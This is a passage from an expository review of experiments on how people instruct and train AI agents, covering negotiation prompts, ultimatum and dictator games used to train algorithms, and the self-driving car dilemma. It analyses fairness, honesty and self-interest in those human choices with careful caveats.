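| Negative emotions, such as anger | Tough | 3.59 | 3.99 |
| Negative emotions, such as anger | Fair | 3.93 | 3.50 |

People who had faced a tough opponent became more willing to let their agent lie or show anger. They did not become more willing to authorise ordinary hard bargaining, such as a high opening demand, even though their opponent had bargained that way. Mell and colleagues think that even a short negotiation can make people abandon their concern for fairness.

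Before the negotiation, the group that would face a tough opponent happened to be less willing to authorise lying than the other group. Afterwards, the groups differed by only 0.25 points, about one standard error, which could easily be chance. Some of the apparent hardening may therefore be an unusually low starting score returning to normal.

No agent acted on these ratings, so approving of a lie had no consequences. Participants also didn't rate the tactics for their own use. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would let an agent tell lies they wouldn't tell personally.

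### Prompts for negotiating agents

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write prompts (instructions) for AI agents that haggled over a used car. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 to divide between them. Participants wrote one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller, and could test both in simulations as often as they liked. Other participants negotiated with each other directly.

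Many of the agents' deals split the money evenly, and another cluster of outcomes was at zero, which is what both sides gain when they fail to agree. The results varied at least as much as those of direct negotiations, and they depended on who had written the prompts. The effects of gender and personality were sometimes the reverse of those in direct negotiations. This doesn't fit well with the idea that instructing an agent just strengthens a person's existing values, which should have made the usual effects larger instead of reversing them.

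However, the experiment wasn't designed to find out what people value. Imas and colleagues told everyone to get as much of the $4,000 as possible and tied their bonuses to the result, so a fair-minded participant had good reason to write a tough prompt. The differences may mostly reflect what the researchers call "machine fluency", the skill of getting an agent to do what one wants. The results don't show that people ask for tougher deals through an agent than they would pursue themselves.

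People may also write harsh prompts because they think harshness works. In an online competition in February 2025, people from around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Vaccaro, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best, but that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the paper on the competition, reports that warmth helped agents reach deals, while dominance helped them claim a larger share. Because contests encourage people to try to win, the entrants' prompts are a poor guide to how they would treat a seller they might meet again.

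A principal may not have to write the prompt. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the language model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Their answers became the instructions for agents that traded real goods. Such an interviewer could ask whether the agent may lie about its principal's lowest price. If Köbis and colleagues are right about vagueness, people should authorise fewer lies when they have to answer that question than when they only ask for a good price.

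### What separates these tasks from the cooperative ones

The table compares the bargaining offers and the air-conditioning game with the tasks in which programming made people less honest or less helpful.

| Task | What the principal specifies | Who loses if the principal takes more | Compared with direct play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an offer | An amount | The other player | More generous |
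| Using air conditioning | On or off | The other drivers | More cooperative |
| Reporting die rolls by rule | Each report | The experimenters | Less honest |
| Reporting die rolls by dial | A balance of accuracy and profit | The experimenters | Much less honest |
| Trading chips | A complete program | The players who need help | Less helpful |

Participants who wrote explicit rules for reporting die rolls cheated more than those who reported the rolls themselves, so explicit instructions alone don't make people behave well. But these participants were taking a few cents from a research budget, while a stingy offer or a running air conditioner leaves other participants worse off. People may find it easier to justify cheating when they can't picture anyone who loses. The tax task had a clearer victim, the Red Cross, but Köbis and colleagues didn't test rules or a dial in that task.

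When people played directly, 95 percent were honest, so honesty could hardly rise, and almost anything that changed their answers would lower it. Direct players in the first bargaining experiment offered well under half of the tickets, which left much more room for generosity to increase. If giving instructions only makes people's choices less extreme, it could look like a moral improvement in the bargaining task and a moral failure in the honesty task.

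The difficulty of the instruction probably explains some of the results for Colored Trails. It is easy to program a car to turn off its air conditioning, but an agent that helps others on reasonable terms has to judge what they need and whether they will keep their promises. Where experimenters reward people only for winning, as in the car negotiations, participants who bargain hard may just be following the rules.

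An experiment could test the effect of vagueness by using the air-conditioning game with two kinds of instruction. Some participants would program the car to turn its air conditioning on or off, and others would set a dial between "save energy" and "maximize comfort". Both groups would decide in advance and use the same kind of machine, and their energy use would affect the other drivers in the same way. If the second group used more energy, deciding in advance would not be enough to make people cooperate, and how they had to phrase their instructions would also matter.

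## Machines that will decide for other people

People who set a dial to "maximize profit" kept whatever their program earned. But a program that learns from its users may later apply what it has learned to people who didn't train it. Suppose Ruth is the responder in ultimatum games, and a company uses her answers to train a program that will make offers to strangers. If she refuses $2 out of $10, she loses the $2, but the program may learn to offer the strangers more.

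Ruth is now choosing for other people, but she is more like a donor than a surrogate. A daughter who picks a treatment for her father doesn't undergo it herself, whereas Ruth pays each time she teaches the program something. She may do so to help the strangers, or to set a norm by answering as she thinks everyone ought to. She may behave better because something is recording her choices. She may also expect to face the program herself one day and want good offers from it.

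### Teaching an AI to make fair offers

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) asked 213 people online to respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from people and half from an AI. The experimenters told 110 of the participants that their answers would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session. The other 103 read nothing about training. Everyone answered the offers one at a time as they arrived, so deciding early or facing a long list of cases can't explain a difference between the groups.

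The trainers accepted fewer offers of $1 to $3 than the control group (*p* = .01; *d* ≈ 0.36, calculated from the published statistics). The two groups accepted offers of $4 or more about equally often. Whether a person or an AI had made the offer had no significant effect.

A selfish trainer had good reason to refuse. The experimenters paid participants 5 percent of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, and promised 15 percent in the follow-up. If each amount came up equally often, half of the offers were below $4, and those averaged $2. Someone who refused them all therefore gave up an expected

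½ × $2 × 0.05 = 5 cents.

If the follow-up also paid for a single round, an AI that had learned to offer her $1 more on average would earn her an extra 15 cents. She would make more money overall if her refusals raised its average offer by more than about 33 cents.

The second experiment removed this motive for some of the trainers. It split about 335 participants into three groups. One group was told they would meet the AI they trained, another was told that only other participants would meet it, and a control group again read nothing about training. Both groups of trainers accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group (*d* was roughly 0.6 for those who would meet the AI and 0.7 for those who would not). The two groups of trainers did not differ significantly (*p* = .69), although the experiment could have missed a fairly small difference. So people will pay to train an AI even when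 they don't expect to benefit from it themselves.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want to make AI fair, but they also mention the possibility that participants may have trained the AI for others in the hope that others were doing the same for them. TRIADS, the Washington University institute that helped to fund the research, describes a further version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI. It reports similar results again but gives no figures. If this holds up, neither returning a favour nor helping the next participant can be the whole explanation.

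Feeling watched is a harder explanation to rule out. Unlike the control group, the trainers saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder in every round that the offer would train an AI. People often behave better when they feel watched, and the reminder may also have suggested that the experimenters were interested in fairness. A control group that saw the same webcam with the words "answer recorded" would separate the effect of training from the effect of being watched. Refusing an offer also cost very little, and the researchers acknowledge that people might train an AI less fairly if refusing cost them more.

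### Refusals that continued after the training

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five experiments in which people training an AI changed their behaviour in the same way whether or not they could benefit directly. They also invited participants to play again and told them that this time their answers would not train anything. Those who had trained an AI before still behaved differently, which suggests that they had not been refusing low offers only to teach it.

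The researchers call this a habit. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool says that the behaviour "continued even when it was not called for anymore". But one earlier session is not much time to form a habit, and people may have wanted to be consistent. Somebody who has spent 24 rounds refusing anything under $4 has in effect adopted a rule, and she might feel foolish if she accepted $2 the next time. In either case, she has no reason to go on refusing for a stranger's benefit or for the sake of a later meeting with the AI. Feeling watched is also a weaker explanation for the second session, because people have less reason to feel watched when their answers no longer train anything.

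Kool also suggests that the trainers may not have been thinking about the future. The experiment could just have brought out their natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair. This is possible, because the team did not ask participants about their motives. But the control group presumably had the same tendency, so something about the training must have strengthened it. A reminder that makes people think about fairness would be enough to do that.

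*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the team's next study, made fairness more expensive. Participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they or other participants would make in a follow-up session. Suppose Ruth will be the proposer next time and the AI will answer her. She can offer $1 and keep $9 if she has taught it to accept anything, but she can keep at most $6 if she has taught it to refuse less than $4. A selfish trainer should therefore accept every offer, because this earns her money now and lets her keep more later.

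Participants in the three experiments rejected unfair offers anyway. This is better evidence against selfish planning than the earlier experiments provide, and it also suggests that concern for other users matters less. An AI that refuses low offers can leave human proposers with nothing, and it isn't clear who benefits unless proposers also learn to be fairer to people. The wish to set a norm explains the rejections more easily, because Ruth may feel that a low offer deserves to be refused whoever receives it.

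Treiman and colleagues see the refusals as a sign of fast, intuitive thinking, arguing that slow deliberation would have led people to accept. But people can think hard and still decide that a principle is worth losing a few cents for. Their choices don't show how long they thought, so a convincing test would have to limit or extend their time to decide.

### When one user gains at another's expense

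In the games where an AI learned to make offers, all its future human partners were responders, so a fair AI would help them all. Many systems instead have to choose between their users. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, studied this with dictator games, where teaching the AI to be selfish helps a later dictator and hurts a later receiver.

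The participants were students in Frankfurt who took part online in 2020. Each of the 161 dictators chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with the same anonymous partner. Both had earned the same amount beforehand by doing tedious tasks, so the dictator could not claim to deserve more. A machine-learning algorithm then used her 30 choices to predict what she would choose in a 31st case, and made that choice for her. The experimenters paid both people according to one of the 30 choices and the algorithm's decision.

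The researchers varied who else the algorithm would decide for and how its decisions affected the dictator's money. The last column covers only choices where one option was better for the dictator and the other for the receiver.

| Whom the algorithm decided for | What the dictator got from its decisions | Dictators | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own pair | Her own share | 34 | 66% |
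| Her own pair and a later pair | Her own share | 34 | 68% |
| Her own pair and a later pair | Her own share, plus half of what the later dictator got | 30 | 73% |
| Her own pair and a later pair | Her own share, plus half of what either the later dictator or the later receiver got, with equal chances | 31 | 48% |
| Her own pair | Either her own share or the receiver's, with equal chances | 32 | 58% |

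Dictators who knew that their choices would also affect a later pair were no less selfish than those whose choices affected only their own pair. This is some evidence against the idea that people behave better whenever a machine will apply their choices to others. But with 34 dictators in each group, the result doesn't rule out a drop of about 10 percentage points in selfish choices. A dictator's influence on the later pair was also diluted, because the later dictator's own 30 choices would count just as much.

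Selfishness fell sharply, from 73 to 48 percent, when dictators might receive half of the later receiver's payoff instead of the later dictator's (*p* < .001). Some of this is self-interest. Suppose that *D* is what an option gives the dictator and *R* is what it gives the receiver, and that the algorithm will choose as she does. She gets *D* from her own choice, *D* from the algorithm's decision for her pair, and half of either *D* or *R* from its decision for the later pair. On average, she can expect

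2*D* + ¼(*D* + *R*) = 2.25*D* + 0.25*R*.

The receiver's payoff makes up a tenth of the total weight, so a purely selfish dictator would give up $1 only if the receiver gained more than $9. Klockmann and colleagues estimated that a typical dictator in this group put a weight of about 0.51 on the receiver's payoff when the dictator was better off than the receiver, which means she would give up $1 for the receiver to gain about 98 cents. In the group with no chance of a swap, the weight was 0.34, and the receiver had to gain about $1.92 for the dictator to give up $1.

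The researchers compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own position in it. Someone who might be either dictator or receiver has a reason to treat both fairly. On this view, the prospect of being on either side of the machine's decisions changes people's choices much more than knowing that strangers will live with those decisions.

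Another, simpler explanation is that a dictator whose payoff might be swapped has to look at the receiver's payoff to work out what she might earn, and may then find it harder to ignore. Dictators who faced a possible swap in the later pair averaged 13.9 seconds per choice, against 9.9 seconds for those who would certainly get half of the later dictator's payoff. The more complicated rules may account for the extra time, and the researchers had not planned this analysis. Still, the fairest group was also the slowest, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the fair choice is the quick one.

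Comparing the two groups that faced a possible swap shows whether the later pair mattered. Dictators made fewer selfish choices when a later pair was involved (48 percent against 58 percent, *p* = .039), although they had a weaker financial reason to care about the receiver. This suggests concern for later users, but after the researchers corrected for their many comparisons, the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. The dictators also responded to the total payoff. When the selfish option produced more money overall, over 90 percent in both groups took it.

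Feeling watched can't explain any of these differences, because every dictator trained an algorithm. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show whether training an algorithm changes behaviour. Testing that would require a group who played ordinary dictator games, like the control group in the ultimatum experiments.

The two sets of experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. A responder who refuses a stingy offer punishes someone who has just treated her badly, and her refusal also trains the AI. A dictator has nobody to punish, and she can help a later receiver only by giving up money herself and teaching the algorithm to take some from a later dictator.

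### One trainer among many

Real systems usually learn from a great many people, so each person can reasonably think her own choices hardly matter. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions counted in an algorithm's training, an approach also described in an earlier working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022). People showed less concern for others when their own decisions counted for less, and the resulting algorithms favoured selfish decisions. The researchers report that neither changed incentives nor effects on outsiders can account for this, and they think large datasets give people an excuse for selfishness.

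Being one of many trainers is not a very good excuse. Suppose Ruth is the only person who trains an algorithm, and it makes one decision for one pair. Now suppose she supplies 1 percent of the training data, and the algorithm makes a decision for each of 100 pairs. If her influence is proportional to her share of the data, she has a hundredth of the effect on each pair, but her total effect across the 100 pairs is the same. A larger dataset reduces her total effect only if the number of people affected grows more slowly than the number of trainers.

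People don't seem to see it this way. The result also doesn't fit the idea that people always set a norm when they train a machine, since a norm should apply to everyone, however many others contribute. It resembles the finding that people cheat more when they can give a program a vague goal. In both cases, people can affect the outcome while telling themselves that somebody or something else decided it. This is a reason to doubt that people will be as fair when training systems that learn from large numbers of users as the participants who trained an AI in the ultimatum game were.

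### A car for everyone and a car for oneself

An engineer who writes the rules for a self-driving car has much more influence than someone who supplies a few training examples. In an emergency, the car might have to sacrifice its passenger or hit several pedestrians. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in 2016 that people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but would rather ride in one that protected them.

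People were answering two separate questions, one about how cars in general should behave and one about which car to have. A person who cares only about her own safety could give both answers, so the answers don't necessarily show a self-other difference, even though people seem to want one thing for others and another for themselves.

Suppose each emergency involves one passenger and five pedestrians. Over her lifetime, Ruth has a 1 in a million chance of being the passenger and a 5 in a million chance of being one of the pedestrians. The table gives her chance of dying, in millionths.

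| | Other cars save the most people | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's car saves the most people | 1 | 6 |
| Ruth's car protects her | 0 | 5 |

Ruth is slightly safer in a car that protects her, whatever the other cars do. But if everybody buys such a car, her risk is 5 in a million instead of 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the choice about air conditioning, in which people who programmed a car for themselves cooperated more than drivers did. Only a few points were at stake there, so somebody choosing a car for her own protection may not show the same restraint.

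Reasoning from behind Rawls's veil leads to the answer people gave about cars in general. If Ruth knows only that she will be one of the six people in the emergency, her chance of dying is one in six when the car saves the most people and five in six when it protects the passenger. When she shops for a car, however, she knows she would be the passenger. Klockmann and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which people who reasoned from behind such a veil made choices that were better for the group.

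Self-interest may not be the only reason for the gap. People give up nothing by approving of self-sacrifice in a survey, and they may say what they think a good person would say. Under the social values account, that approval would be a guide to what they choose for others, but it matters which others they have in mind. In Stone and colleagues' experiments, students took fewer risks with a friend's safety than with their own, so people might well choose the protective car for a friend too. If they did, the gap would be between how people treat passengers and how they treat pedestrians, and would have little to do with whether they were choosing for themselves or for someone else. An experimenter could test this by asking people to pick a car for a friend while keeping all the other cars on the road the same.

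The answer also depends on who writes the rule. A regulator who sets one rule for every car is choosing between a risk of 1 and a risk of 5, so even a selfish voter in this example should want the rule that saves the most people. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants nevertheless disapproved of laws that would force cars to sacrifice their passengers, which this simple kind of self-interest doesn't explain. A carmaker, however, sells to one buyer at a time, so it has a reason to offer each buyer a car that protects its passengers.
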